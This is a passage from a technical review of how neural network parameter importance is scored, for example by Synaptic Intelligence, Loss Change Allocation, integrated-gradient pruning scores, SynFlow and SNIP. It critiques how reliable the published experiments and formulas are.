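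In the two-step run with ξ = 0, both weights have an Ω of 2.2. They should be equal, but both values are above the true ½h of 1 because training stopped short of the minimum and the running totals are too high. With ξ = 0.1, the values become 0.41 and 1.89, and the weight that hardly moved looks unimportant again. Zenke and colleagues used ξ = 0.1 on permuted MNIST, a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. A later analysis by Frederik Benzing found that the net movements there were so small that ξ made up nearly the whole denominator. The division therefore had almost no effect on the ranking.

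For models with many parameters, Zenke and colleagues could derive the link to curvature only in special cases. If the loss is quadratic, the credits averaged over random starting points are proportional to the diagonal of the Hessian. From a single starting point, the normalised scores match the diagonal if the Hessian has no cross terms or if the loss curves in only one direction. Zenke and colleagues expected no simple relation for general losses. Still, the credit does not fall to zero at a minimum of the loss, as the first-order score does, because it includes gradients from earlier in the run.

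The method reduced forgetting. In one test, a network learned five tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two digits apart. The network lost only a little accuracy with the penalty, whereas without it, accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance by the end.

### Loss Change Allocation

*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used credit to study training itself. Its method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each parameter's movement at every step by its gradient on the whole training set. The values keep the sign of the loss change, so a negative value means that the parameter helped reduce the loss.

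To account for curvature within a step, they replace the gradient at its start with a weighted average:

(gradient at the start + 4 × gradient at the midpoint + gradient at the end) ÷ 6

If the error is still too large, Lan and colleagues divide the step into shorter pieces until the values add up to within 0.001 of the actual change in loss at each step and within 1% over the whole run. In the two-step example, this average recovers the exact credits of 0.0375 and 0.9375. The method is considerably slower than ordinary training because it computes several full gradients per step, but it was still usable on small and medium-sized networks.

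They applied it to four networks that classify digits or small photographs. Among parameters that had any effect, only 50.2% to 57.8% helped in an average step, depending on the network and optimiser. Most individual parameters also helped in only about half of the steps. In ResNet-20, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. A parameter's total credit is therefore often a small amount left after large positive and negative contributions cancel, so a small error in each contribution can change the ranking substantially.

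In ten runs of ResNet-20 with stochastic gradient descent, the movements of the first and last layers raised the training loss overall. Lan and colleagues suggest that these layers lagged slightly behind the others as the weights oscillated. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values significantly improved training. A ranking by credit would put the last layer near the bottom, even though the network can't do without it to turn the features computed by earlier layers into class scores.

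### Noise from the minibatch

Ordinary training computes each update from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. SI reuses the minibatch gradient to measure the slope, which saves computation but biases the credit upwards.

Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.1 on the whole training set, but 1.1 on half the minibatches and −0.9 on the rest. With a learning rate of 1, the credit per step should average 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. SI instead squares the minibatch gradient, which gives 1.21 or 0.81, for an average of 1.01, about a hundred times too high. In general, if the minibatch gradient is g + σ, where g is the full gradient and σ is noise with mean zero, its square averages g² plus the mean of σ². The noise term is never negative, so it builds up over the run.

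Zenke and colleagues warned that noise would typically make their scores too high, and they compensated with a smaller c. But changing c can't correct the ranking, because c scales every score equally while the amount of noise differs between parameters. Karnin's shortcut has the same weakness if the updates come from minibatches, since it also adds up squared changes.

### What Synaptic Intelligence measures in practice

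*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) separated the noise in SI's scores from the credit. One version of SI measured the slope on a second, independent minibatch, which removes the bias. Another multiplied each update by the difference between the two minibatch gradients, which leaves only noise. If SI worked because it measures credit, the noise-only version should have failed.

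Benzing tested them on ten permuted MNIST tasks and on six tasks made from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Score used to protect parameters | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, noise only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 97.1% | 73.1% |

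In these tests, the noise-only scores worked at least as well as the original ones for choosing which parameters to protect. Summed over all parameters, the bias was five to six times as large as the credit it obscured. Removing the bias made the scores measure credit more accurately, and they tracked the fall in loss much better, but the choice of parameters to protect got worse.

Both Zenke and colleagues and Benzing used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the parameter's squared minibatch gradients. When noise dominates, each step adds roughly the squared minibatch gradient divided by √v to the SI total. The squared gradient averages about v, so the total is roughly proportional to √v. On permuted MNIST, the correlation between SI scores and √v was close to 1.

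In turn, v approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures sensitivity. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), an older method of preventing forgetting, uses that diagonal as its score. SI is therefore close to the square root of EWC's score, and mostly measures sensitivity near the end of training rather than credit along the path. Benzing found that Memory Aware Synapses, which scores parameters by how strongly they affect the output after training, also approximates this square root. He acknowledges that the square root itself has no clear theoretical interpretation.

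Credit still has some value despite this result. Even without the bias, SI reached 96.3% on permuted MNIST, whereas protecting all parameters equally gave 88% and protecting them by magnitude gave less than 95%. On the first CIFAR task, a small fraction of weights had large scores that came mainly from the true gradient rather than from noise, and these weights matter most to someone looking for the most important parameters. Both networks were small, and Benzing chose the penalty strength on permuted MNIST using the test data, though he did so for every method.

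### The optimiser and the batch size

What SI computes depends on the optimiser. Suppose two parameters have noise-dominated minibatch gradients with typical sizes of 1 and 10. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, SI adds up squared gradients, so the scores are in the ratio 1 to 100. Adam divides by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients, so the ratio becomes 1 to 10. An optimiser that divided by v would give both parameters the same score. In Benzing's one test with stochastic gradient descent, on permuted MNIST, SI performed about as well as with Adam and still did better than its unbiased version.

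Learning-rate decay gives more weight to gradients from early in training. SI also adds up contributions across training steps without dividing by the number of steps, so a task with a small dataset tends to get less protection. Benzing suggests that these effects may explain some of SI's poor results in earlier comparisons, but leaves that for others to test.

He did test the effect of batch size. A larger minibatch gives a less noisy gradient, which should make SI a better measure of credit but weaken its link to the Fisher matrix. When he raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.2% on permuted MNIST and from 74.4% to 70.0% on the CIFAR tasks.

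To protect parameters, Benzing recommends measuring √v directly, a method he calls Second-Order Synapses. With large batches, the method estimates v from the difference between two minibatch gradients, which isolates the noise. It reached 97.1% and 74.4% with batches of 2,048. To measure credit, he recommends the version with two independent minibatches, which could make Loss Change Allocation practical for larger models because it doesn't require gradients on the whole training set.

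SI is still used. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025) applies it to speech recognition alongside Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), and describes SI as a first-order measure and EWC as a second-order one. If Benzing is right, this difference largely disappears in practice.

*Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a variant of SI as a baseline in a setting without task boundaries. The variant divides the running total by the sum of squared updates instead of the square of the net movement. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, each step adds (Δw)²/η to the total and (Δw)² to the divisor, so every parameter that has moved appreciably would score about 1/η. Any useful ranking would have to come from something else that affects the updates, such as momentum or the penalty.

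## Do integrated scores rank parameters better in practice?

Experiments on pruning and fine-tuning mostly favour integrated scores over first-order ones, but the gains are often small and the comparisons have gaps. Most measure a network's accuracy after pruning or fine-tuning with each score, which tests whether the score is useful but not whether it estimates removal effects correctly.

### Shrinking one neuron at a time

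In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) designed an integrated score to handle saturated neurons, whose gradients are small at first but grow as the weights shrink. They plotted the gradients of randomly chosen neurons in two layers of an image classifier, and some rose considerably as the weights shrank to zero.

Their method takes a neuron's weight vector W and multiplies it repeatedly by a number μ slightly below 1, such as 0.95. After s steps the vector is μˢW. The score adds up

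‖μˢW‖ × ‖gradient at μˢW‖

over all the steps, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The method removes the lowest-scoring neuron in a layer, scores the remaining ones again and repeats.

Yvinec and colleagues compared this score with simpler ones on ResNet-56, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.46% accuracy before pruning. The table gives its accuracy after pruning, which they say they measured without fine-tuning.

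| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Magnitude × gradient | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Gradient, summed along the path | 93.01% | 91.90% | 77.20% |
| Magnitude × gradient, summed along the path | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

Summing magnitude times gradient along the path, instead of computing it at a single point, raises accuracy by 0.87 percentage points when 75% of parameters are removed and by 2.52 points when 85% are removed. Both gains are several times the standard deviation between runs. At 90% removal the gain is 75 points, because pruning with the single-point score reduces accuracy to chance level for ten classes.

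The result at 90% is also the least reliable. The figures 77.20% and 85.38% appear in another table of the same paper as results with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, done after all the pruning for the first figure and spread between the layers for the second. The networks pruned to 90% with integrated scores may therefore have been fine-tuned when the others weren't. The results at 85% are odd too, since 92.80% without fine-tuning is higher than the 92.59% that the other table gives for 1,000 steps of fine-tuning after pruning.

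### Lengths in place of signed products

Only one neuron's weights move at a time, so this is a single-parameter path, on which an integrated score can equal the removal effect exactly. To get the removal effect, one has to multiply each weight by its own gradient, keep the signs and add up the products:

removal effect = ∫₀¹ W · ∇f(αW) dα

Here f(αW) is the output with the neuron's weights scaled by α and everything else unchanged, and ∇f is the gradient for those weights.

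Yvinec and colleagues multiply the lengths of the two vectors instead, which discards their directions. Suppose W = (3, 4) and the gradient is (4, −3). The products of their entries are 12 and −12, which sum to 0, so shrinking the neuron slightly has almost no effect on f. But both vectors have length 5, so this point contributes 25 to the score. Changes along the path can't cancel either. If f rises by 1 and then falls by 1 as the neuron shrinks, the removal effect is 0, but both changes add to the score.

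The product of the lengths is never smaller than the size of the signed sum. With small enough steps, the score multiplied by 1 − μ is therefore an upper limit on the removal effect in either direction. A neuron with a low score is safe to remove on its own, but one with a high score may not be important. The score is therefore better suited to finding neurons to prune than to finding the most important ones.

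Yvinec and colleagues also state that their sum approximates the integral of the gradient's length, up to a constant factor. But the factor is ‖W‖ ÷ (1 − μ), which differs between neurons because ‖W‖ does, so the sum and the integral can rank neurons differently.

The comparison doesn't include direct removal, the obvious alternative, which needs much less computation. With μ = 0.95, it takes 45 steps to shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. To remove 48 of the 64 neurons in a layer one at a time, the method has to compute 64 + 63 + … + 17 = 1,944 scores. At 45 steps each, that takes about 87,000 gradient calculations, while direct removal takes about 2,000 forward passes. The path could still produce a better ranking, especially if fine-tuning follows, but only a test against direct removal could show this.

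The paper's other results compare complete pruning methods. On ResNet-50, for instance, its method removed 50.80% of the parameters, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, fell from 76.15% to 76.05%. The earlier methods listed beside it did worse, but they differ from it in more than the score.

### From the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one

*IGU-LoRA* uses integrated scores to choose the rank of each LoRA correction, which is the number of pieces to keep. AdaLoRA solves the same problem with a first-order score. IGU-LoRA multiplies the correction by α and raises α from 0 to 1, so the path runs from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. The score of each entry in the correction is its absolute value times the absolute value of its average gradient along the path. A low score doesn't show that the underlying pretrained weight is unimportant, and the same is true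 whenever the baseline is a working network.

Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, averaged 59.17% accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks with IGU-LoRA, 57.67% with AdaLoRA and 56.57% with plain LoRA. To measure how much the path contributes, the paper also tests versions with fewer points and one without α. The table gives accuracy on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

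| Method | BoolQ | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 80.32% | 33.27% | 56.80% |
| IGU-LoRA without α | 81.87% | 33.76% | 57.82% |
| IGU-LoRA, 4 points | 82.02% | 33.83% | 57.93% |
| IGU-LoRA, 10 points | 82.14% | 33.95% | 58.05% |
| IGU-LoRA, 20 points | 82.45% | 34.16% | 58.31% |

The full method beats AdaLoRA by 1.51 points, and the version without α beats it by 1.02. The path therefore adds 0.49 points, and about two-thirds of the improvement comes from something else, such as the way the method smooths its scores. Replacing the method's signal-to-noise ratio with AdaLoRA's product lowers the average by 0.32 points, to 57.99%.

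Accuracy rises steadily with the number of points, as expected if the path helps, but using the full path instead of no path adds only about 19 correct answers out of 3,270 on BoolQ and 5 out of 1,319 on GSM8K. The paper gives medians over five random seeds and reports that BoolQ accuracy varied by only 0.02 points between seeds. One extra correct answer on BoolQ adds 0.03 points, so the reported accuracies can't come from single runs on the full test set. This makes it hard to judge from them whether a gain of half a point exceeds the noise.

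The compared methods also don't always have the same number of trainable parameters. On Llama-2-7B, IGU-LoRA averaged 90.44% accuracy with 40 million trainable parameters, while AdaLoRA averaged 89.91% with 20 million.

All of these results measure task accuracy, which can improve without a more correct ranking. Another experiment comes closer to testing the ranking itself by removing corrections from the fine-tuned model. On BoolQ, removing either of two corrections that had kept 10 pieces lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points, while removing either of two that had kept 5 lowered it by at most 0.10 points. This agrees with the scores, but the experiment covers only four corrections per task, and the ones that mattered more were also twice as large. It also didn't include AdaLoRA's ranking, so it can't show that integration helped.

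*Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that comparing many allocations directly would require repeated fine-tuning or validation, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Its method scores each piece without gradients, by measuring the piece's size and estimating how much that size fluctuates in training. It then removes the pieces with the strongest statistical evidence that their size is below a chosen threshold.

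### An error in the printed estimator

Computing gradients at 20 points for every minibatch would be slow, so IGU-LoRA picks one value of α at random for each minibatch and averages the results of 16 minibatches. The calculation starts from the trapezoidal rule, a standard way to approximate an integral. If g(α) is an entry's gradient at point α and the path has N intervals, the average gradient is approximately

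[g(0) + 2 × (g(1/N) + … + g((N−1)/N)) + g(1)] ÷ 2N

The printed formula for one sample puts a single gradient in place of the whole sum over the N − 1 interior points:

[g(0) + 2g(α) + g(1)] ÷ 2N

If the gradient is 1 everywhere, its average is 1, but the formula returns 4 ÷ 2N = 2/N, or 0.1 for N = 20. Averaging over more samples doesn't help, because every sample returns the same value.

A common factor of 2/N wouldn't change the ranking, but the two endpoints now carry half the weight instead of the 5% they should carry with N = 20. One endpoint is the gradient at the current weights, which is the local information the method was supposed to improve on.

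Using the printed formula instead of the trapezoidal rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two entries both equal 1. The first has a gradient of 1 at both ends of the path and 0.2 in between, while the second has a gradient of 0.5 throughout. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.24 and 0.50, so the second entry matters more. The printed formula gives 0.06 and 0.05, which ranks the first entry higher.

The paper's proof of its error bound uses a different formula, which multiplies the average of the sampled gradients by N − 1. This returns the right answer for a constant gradient. The bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in an entry's score is at most

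|w| × (C₂ ÷ 12N² + kB√(log(1/δ) ÷ M))

where M is the number of samples, C₂ limits how sharply the gradient curves along the path, B limits the gradient's size and k is a constant. The first term shrinks as the path gets more points, and the second as it gets more samples.

The error bound doesn't hold for the printed formula. A constant gradient has no curvature, so C₂ = 0 and the error should disappear as M grows. With the printed formula, the error instead stays at 90% of the true score for N = 20, and adding points makes it worse. This problem doesn't arise if the code follows the proof. But if the code follows the printed formula, the 0.49-point gain came from a mixture of gradients in which the endpoints count for half, so the gain is weak evidence for integration.

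Even with the correct formula, the bound describes an idealised version of the method. The proof assumes that all the samples come from one fixed function g. In the printed algorithm, each sample comes from a new minibatch and follows another training step, so both the data and the weights have changed.

### Averaging over a ball around the weights

Payne and colleagues draw random parameter values from a ball centred on the trained value instead of using a path. They compute the gradient at each value for a sample of training images, then average over the parameter values and images. In their main pruning experiments, they used 32 parameter samples and 32 images.

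They call this measure integrated gradients, but unlike the integrated score, it has no baseline and doesn't multiply the average gradient by the weight's displacement. It therefore estimates a slope rather than a change in f, and the sum of the scores has no particular meaning.

Averaging the gradient over a ball around the trained weights may also add little to the ordinary gradient. If f is quadratic, the gradient changes linearly with the weights, so deviations on opposite sides of the centre cancel and the average equals the gradient at the trained weights. Only third and higher derivatives can make the two differ. Averaging along a path to zero doesn't have this limitation, because the path leads away from the trained weights in only one direction.

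The size of the ball is another difficulty. For a single weight of 0.05 and a radius of 1, the samples come from the range −0.95 to 1.05. Removing the weight takes it only through the values between 0.05 and zero, which make up just 2.5% of that range. Payne and colleagues also examined how the scores are distributed with a radius of 10,000.

They tested the measure by deleting the highest-scoring weights and biases from ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, taking the same proportion from every layer except the last. Performance fell faster than with random deletion for all three radii they tried. The variance of the gradient within the ball also identified important parameters at every radius. A third measure, stability, identified important parameters at a large radius but unimportant ones at a small radius. These tests show that the measures contain some information about importance. But they compare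 the measures only with random deletion, which is easy to beat, so they can't show whether averaging over a ball improves on a gradient at a single point.

### Comparing ten scores

*SAFER* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) compares ten scores under the same conditions, including weight times gradient and an integrated version. The integrated version adds up the gradients as a layer's weights shrink towards zero but, again, does not multiply by the weight.

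Their first test is one of the few to compare rankings with measured damage. They trained thousands of small networks to separate two groups of points, disturbed one layer at a time, for example by setting random weights to zero or adding random noise, and ranked the layers by how much the output changed. They counted how often each score put all the layers in that order, which is a strict test because a single misplaced layer counts as a complete failure. Weight times gradient succeeded in 43% of cases on average and the integrated version in 36%. The gap was wider, at 76% and 59%, when random weights were set to zero in plain networks without skip connections. For transformers, the design behind language models, neither score exceeded 1%.

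The integrated version did better at choosing neurons within a layer. In a second test, Yvinec and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons from ResNet-8, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, without fine-tuning. One score determined how many neurons to remove from each layer, and another determined which ones. They tried all 100 combinations.

| Score | Average accuracy when it chose the neurons within each layer | Average accuracy when it set the amount per layer |
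|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 30% | 46% |
| Gradient | 42% | 63% |
| Weight × gradient | 61% | 50% |
| Integrated version | 74% | 51% |

When the number of neurons to choose from each layer was fixed, the integrated score chose them better than weight times gradient in 8 of 10 cases. It had almost no advantage in setting those numbers. It was also slightly worse at deciding how many bits to give each layer of ResNet-50, where weight times gradient gave 0.01 to 2.5 points higher accuracy with all four quantization methods. The integrated score may be weaker across layers partly because it isn't multiplied by the weight, and gradients alone depend on the scale of each layer's weights.

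The same experiment shows how much the removal schedule matters. With weight times gradient as the score, accuracy ranged from 18% to 82%, depending only on how many neurons were removed from each layer. That 64-point range is far wider than the average accuracy difference between the two scores, which was 13 points.

The evidence is even weaker for single weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) scores individual weights using gradients along a path that changes several internal activations at once. For each of nine tasks, it compares the ten highest-scoring weights in two model checkpoints. The two lists shared no weights on any task. Random lists from so many weights also had no overlap, so the rankings agreed no better than chance. The overlap alone can't show whether the checkpoints rely on different weights or the top of the ranking is unreliable.

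### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same data and the same amount of computation for both scores. An integrated score with 50 path points on 64 images takes as many gradient calculations as a first-order score on 3,200 images. If the first-order score is computed on only 64 images, any advantage of the integrated score may come from the extra computation.

The comparison should also use the same removal schedule for both rankings, with the same number of components removed from each layer and scores recomputed equally often. Any fine-tuning should come after removal and run for the same number of steps. Reporting results from before fine-tuning as well as after would help, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from a poor choice of components.

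The scores should be compared with true removal effects, measured on images that neither score has used. This could separate whether the integrated score in Yvinec and colleagues' pruning results ranks single neurons more accurately from whether it picks better groups to remove together. Answering the second question requires measuring joint removal effects, because a score computed on the joint path can be wrong about each individual removal and still choose a good group. The comparison should also include ranking by direct removal, which measures the effect of removing each filter. For ResNet-56, which has about 2,000 filters, this takes about 2,000 forward passes per batch of images, which a single graphics card can easily handle.

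## Do the scores rank individual weights or only layers?

Most pruning methods rank all the weights in a network together and remove those with the lowest scores. The ranking determines both how many weights each layer loses and which ones, so a good result can come from either. Researchers have separated the two by removing the same number of weights from each layer but choosing them at random. In networks pruned before training, the random choice works about as well. In trained networks, it matters more which weights are removed, but the evidence on whether gradient-based scores rank individual weights reliably is mixed.

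### A conservation law

First-order scores differ between layers partly for a reason unrelated to what the network has learned. Recall that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, doesn't change the output. The derivative of f with respect to c is therefore zero. Raising c slightly above 1 scales every incoming weight up, and every outgoing weight down, by the same percentage. By the chain rule,

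sum of w ∂f/∂w over the incoming weights and bias = sum of w ∂f/∂w over the outgoing weights

Suppose a neuron receives two inputs of 1 through weights of 2 and 1, with no bias, so its output is 3. Its outgoing weights are 4 and −1, and f is the sum of the two products, 12 − 3 = 9. The outgoing scores are 12 and −3. Each incoming weight has a gradient of 4 − 1 = 3, so the incoming scores are 6 and 3. Both pairs of scores add up to 9.

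Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved this law in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* and extended it from neurons to layers. For a ReLU network without biases, the law implies, as Euler's theorem does, that the scores in every layer have the same total. With biases, the total that is the same for every layer is the sum of the scores of that layer's weights and of the biases in that layer and all later ones. The law holds before, during and after training, and f can be the output or the loss.

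If every layer has the same total score, a layer with more weights has a lower average score. SNIP ranks weights by the absolute values of their scores, which don't follow the law exactly, but Tanaka and colleagues found that its average scores were still close to inversely proportional to layer size in VGG-19, an image classifier. They found the same for GraSP, which multiplies each weight by a second-derivative term to estimate how removing it would affect the size of the gradient. The relation to layer size also persisted when they added batch normalization, which breaks the law because the scores of the weights entering a normalized neuron add up to zero.

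### How one ranking can empty a layer

Take a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output. It has no biases, its inputs are all 1, and the weights within each layer are equal and positive. If the output is 1, the scores in each layer add up to 1. The table shows what is left after deleting 10,000 of the 10,500 weights.

| Layer | Weights | Score of each weight | Left after one ranking | Left with repeated rescoring |
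|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 0.0025 | 400 | about 200 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 | about 200 |
| Last | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

Pruning by a single ranking deletes the whole middle layer, so nothing reaches the output. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse. In *Robust Pruning at Initialization* (2020), Hayou, Ton and colleagues had also warned that pruning before training could remove a whole layer.

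In this example, each score gives the exact effect of removing its weight alone, and a weight in the middle layer contributes only 0.0001. Thinning every layer equally at random would also lose almost all of the output, leaving about 0.01% on average. But later training can rebuild a thinned network, while a network with an empty layer can't recover because no gradient passes through that layer.

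Which layer empties first depends on the score used to delete weights. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiments on untrained networks, random deletion first emptied the layer with the fewest weights. Deleting by magnitude first emptied the widest layers, because standard initialisation gives wide layers smaller weights. Deleting by SNIP or GraSP score first emptied the layer with the most weights.

Magnitude acquires a similar bias during training. Under gradient descent with very small steps, ½w² changes at the rate −w ∂L/∂w, which is the negative of the loss's first-order score. The conservation law then implies that the sum of squared weights changes equally fast in every layer of a simple network. In VGG-19, after training on CIFAR-10, the average squared weight in a layer was roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size.

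### SynFlow

Tanaka and colleagues' method, SynFlow, prevents collapse by combining positive scores with repeated rescoring. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and computes each weight's first-order score, with f as the sum of the outputs. Every score is then positive or zero, and in a network without biases every layer has the same total score. Each path from input to output has a product, found by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along it, and a weight's score is the sum of the products for all paths that pass through it.

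SynFlow deletes only a small share of the weights before it scores the rest again. When the middle layer in the example has lost half its weights, its total score is unchanged relative to the other layers, so the average score of its remaining 5,000 weights has doubled by comparison. If the surviving weights in each layer continue to share that layer's total equally, deletion moves on to the first layer once the middle layer is down to about 400 weights, which gives the last column of the table.

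All the scores are positive and each layer has the same total, so one round can empty a layer only if the deleted scores add up to at least that total. Keeping each round below this limit whenever possible therefore avoids collapse until it is unavoidable. Tanaka and colleagues use 100 rounds, each deleting the same fraction of the remaining weights. To keep one weight in a thousand, that fraction is about 6.7%.

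"Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow" compared SynFlow with SNIP, GraSP, magnitude-based deletion and random deletion on 12 combinations of networks and image datasets. SynFlow consistently produced the most accurate networks when less than about 3% of the weights remained. With more weights left, SNIP and GraSP sometimes beat it. Repeatedly rescoring the weights with SNIP delayed collapse but didn't prevent it at the highest deletion rates.

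SynFlow's scores measure how strongly a weight connects the network's input to its output. SynFlow uses no training data, so the scores can't reflect what the network has to learn. They are still competitive with the scores from SNIP, which uses labelled examples. This suggests that SNIP gains little from those examples when it scores an untrained network.

The guarantee also covers only groups of weights that every path through the network must cross. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports that in ResNet-50, SynFlow removed every weight from three of the four layers on skip connections. The network stayed connected because other paths bypassed those layers.

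### Shuffling the choice within each layer

Frankle and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of individual weights matters, as did Su, Chen and colleagues independently in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020). Both groups scored the weights of an untrained network, marked the ones to keep, and shuffled the marks at random within each layer. They then deleted the unmarked weights and trained the rest. If SNIP had kept 50 of 1,000 weights in one layer and 400 of 500 in another, the shuffled network also had 50 and 400, but in random positions.

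Su and colleagues tested SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets on ResNet-32 and VGG-19 with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A lottery ticket is made by training the whole network, keeping its largest weights and resetting them to their initial values. Shuffling did not lower the accuracy of any of the three. Scoring the weights on scrambled images with random labels also did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, as long as the later training used the real data.

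They then chose at random which weights to keep, without using scores, and kept a smaller share in deeper layers according to a simple formula. The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of these networks, the scored ones, and randomly pruned networks that keep the same share in every layer. Before pruning, accuracy was 93.70% for VGG-19 and 94.62% for ResNet-32.

| Network | Weights deleted | SNIP | GraSP | Lottery ticket | Random, smaller share in deeper layers | Random, equal shares |
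|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95% | 93.39% | 92.82% | 93.39% | 93.42% | 89.79% |
| VGG-19 | 98% | 81.37% | 91.90% | 10.00% | 92.45% | 86.31% |
| ResNet-32 | 95% | 91.20% | 91.80% | 91.37% | 91.60% | 90.06% |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 87.94% | 89.21% | 88.92% | 89.10% | 86.52% |

At 98% sparsity, the accuracy of the lottery ticket for VGG-19 fell to chance, and SNIP's accuracy varied widely between runs. Su and colleagues attribute such drops to layers that keep only a few weights. In the other tests, choosing weights at random, but keeping a smaller share of them in deeper layers, came within 0.2 points of the best scoring method or beat it. The share kept in each layer mattered much more than which weights were kept. Keeping equal shares in all layers lowered ResNet-32's accuracy by 2.6 points at 98% sparsity, and reversing the formula so that deeper layers kept larger shares reduced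 it to chance.

Frankle and colleagues tested SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet, and ran a limited set of tests on ResNet-50 with ImageNet. Accuracy after shuffling was the same or higher in every case. SNIP could delete up to 59% of the weights in VGG-16 and 89.3% in ResNet-18 without reducing accuracy, compared with 20% in each network for random deletion. Since shuffled SNIP did as well as SNIP, this advantage over random deletion must come from the number of weights SNIP deletes in each layer.

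Shuffling helped only by repairing a fault in SynFlow. Once SynFlow deletes some of a neuron's outgoing weights, fewer paths run through its incoming weights, so their scores fall and SynFlow is likely to delete them next. With 96.5% of ResNet-18's weights deleted, SynFlow had removed 69% of the neurons entirely, compared with 32% for SNIP. Shuffling the marks reduced SynFlow's figure to 3.5% and made the pruned network more accurate at the highest deletion rates.

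Methods can also delete very different proportions of the weights in a layer and still reach similar accuracy. In ResNet-20, SynFlow deleted less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP deleted more than 60%, yet at the same overall deletion rate, the best and worst of the four methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Frankle and colleagues also reversed each ranking and deleted the highest-scoring weights. Accuracy fell for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, but not for GraSP. Reversing a ranking also changes the number of weights deleted from each layer, so these falls are not clear evidence that the first three methods rank weights correctly. In the toy network, reversing the ranking would empty the last layer first. Tanaka and colleagues make the same point about SynFlow and take the fall in accuracy as evidence that its scores compare layers well. Testing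 the ranking of individual weights would require reversing it within each layer separately.

They also reject the conclusion that shuffling undermines SynFlow, since its theory concerns only avoiding layer collapse. In unpublished tests, shuffling seemed to do more harm in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones. This is plausible because each first-layer weight in a fully connected network connects to a particular pixel, whereas a convolution applies the same weights across the image.

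### The same test on trained networks

Frankle and colleagues repeated the test at the end of training. They scored the trained weights, shuffled the marks within each layer and deleted the unmarked weights. They then trained the network again for the full schedule, starting the surviving weights from their trained values. The table gives the effect of shuffling on the final accuracy.

| Score | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
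|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | lower | lower | lower |
| SNIP (absolute weight times gradient) | slightly lower | about the same | clearly lower |
| GraSP | the same | higher at low deletion rates | lower at the highest deletion rates |
| SynFlow | higher | lower at high deletion rates | lower at high deletion rates |

Magnitude pruning clearly depends on the individual weights. ResNet-20 kept its full accuracy with up to 73.8% of its weights deleted by magnitude, but only up to 49% when the deletion marks were shuffled. The results for SNIP are less clear. Frankle and colleagues also varied when in training they pruned, using one deletion rate per network. In that test SNIP behaved much like magnitude pruning, and shuffling began to reduce accuracy early in training. At the highest deletion rates, however, some of the SNIP networks pruned at the end of training failed to converge.

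Because the full retraining can repair the damage from a poor choice of weights, this is a weak test of whether a score estimates the effect of removal. Tests without retraining are more informative. In the ResNet-8 test by Yvinec and colleagues, choosing neurons within each layer by weight times gradient worked much better than choosing them by magnitude, and the correlations Molchanov and colleagues reported within the layers of ResNet-101 were well above zero. First-order scores therefore do rank neurons and filters within the layers of trained networks, but neither experiment tested single weights.

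Su and colleagues also tested trained networks, but they kept the same surviving weights and shuffled their values within each layer. With 95% of ResNet-32's weights deleted by magnitude, this lowered its accuracy after retraining from 93.02% to 91.29%, about the same as for a lottery ticket. The trained values are therefore useful only in their own positions, but this doesn't show that the right weights survived, because shuffling would disrupt any set of trained weights.

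### Why scores before training may differ

Before training, all the weights in a layer are random draws from the same distribution, and no neuron has a role. One neuron's weights may score higher than another's only because of the particular numbers drawn, which training will change. Differences between layers last longer because they come from each layer's size, position and initial scale. This would explain why a score on an untrained network can be informative about layers but not about individual weights.

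Several results fit this explanation. When Frankle and colleagues gave the surviving weights new random values before training, accuracy didn't change for any of the four methods. When they initialised every layer with the same variance, magnitude pruning did no better than random deletion, so the only useful information it had been using was the scale of each layer. For lottery tickets, a trained network is used to choose which weights to keep, but once the weights return to their initial values, shuffling those choices does no harm. The ranking appears to be informative about the trained values rather than about the positions alone.

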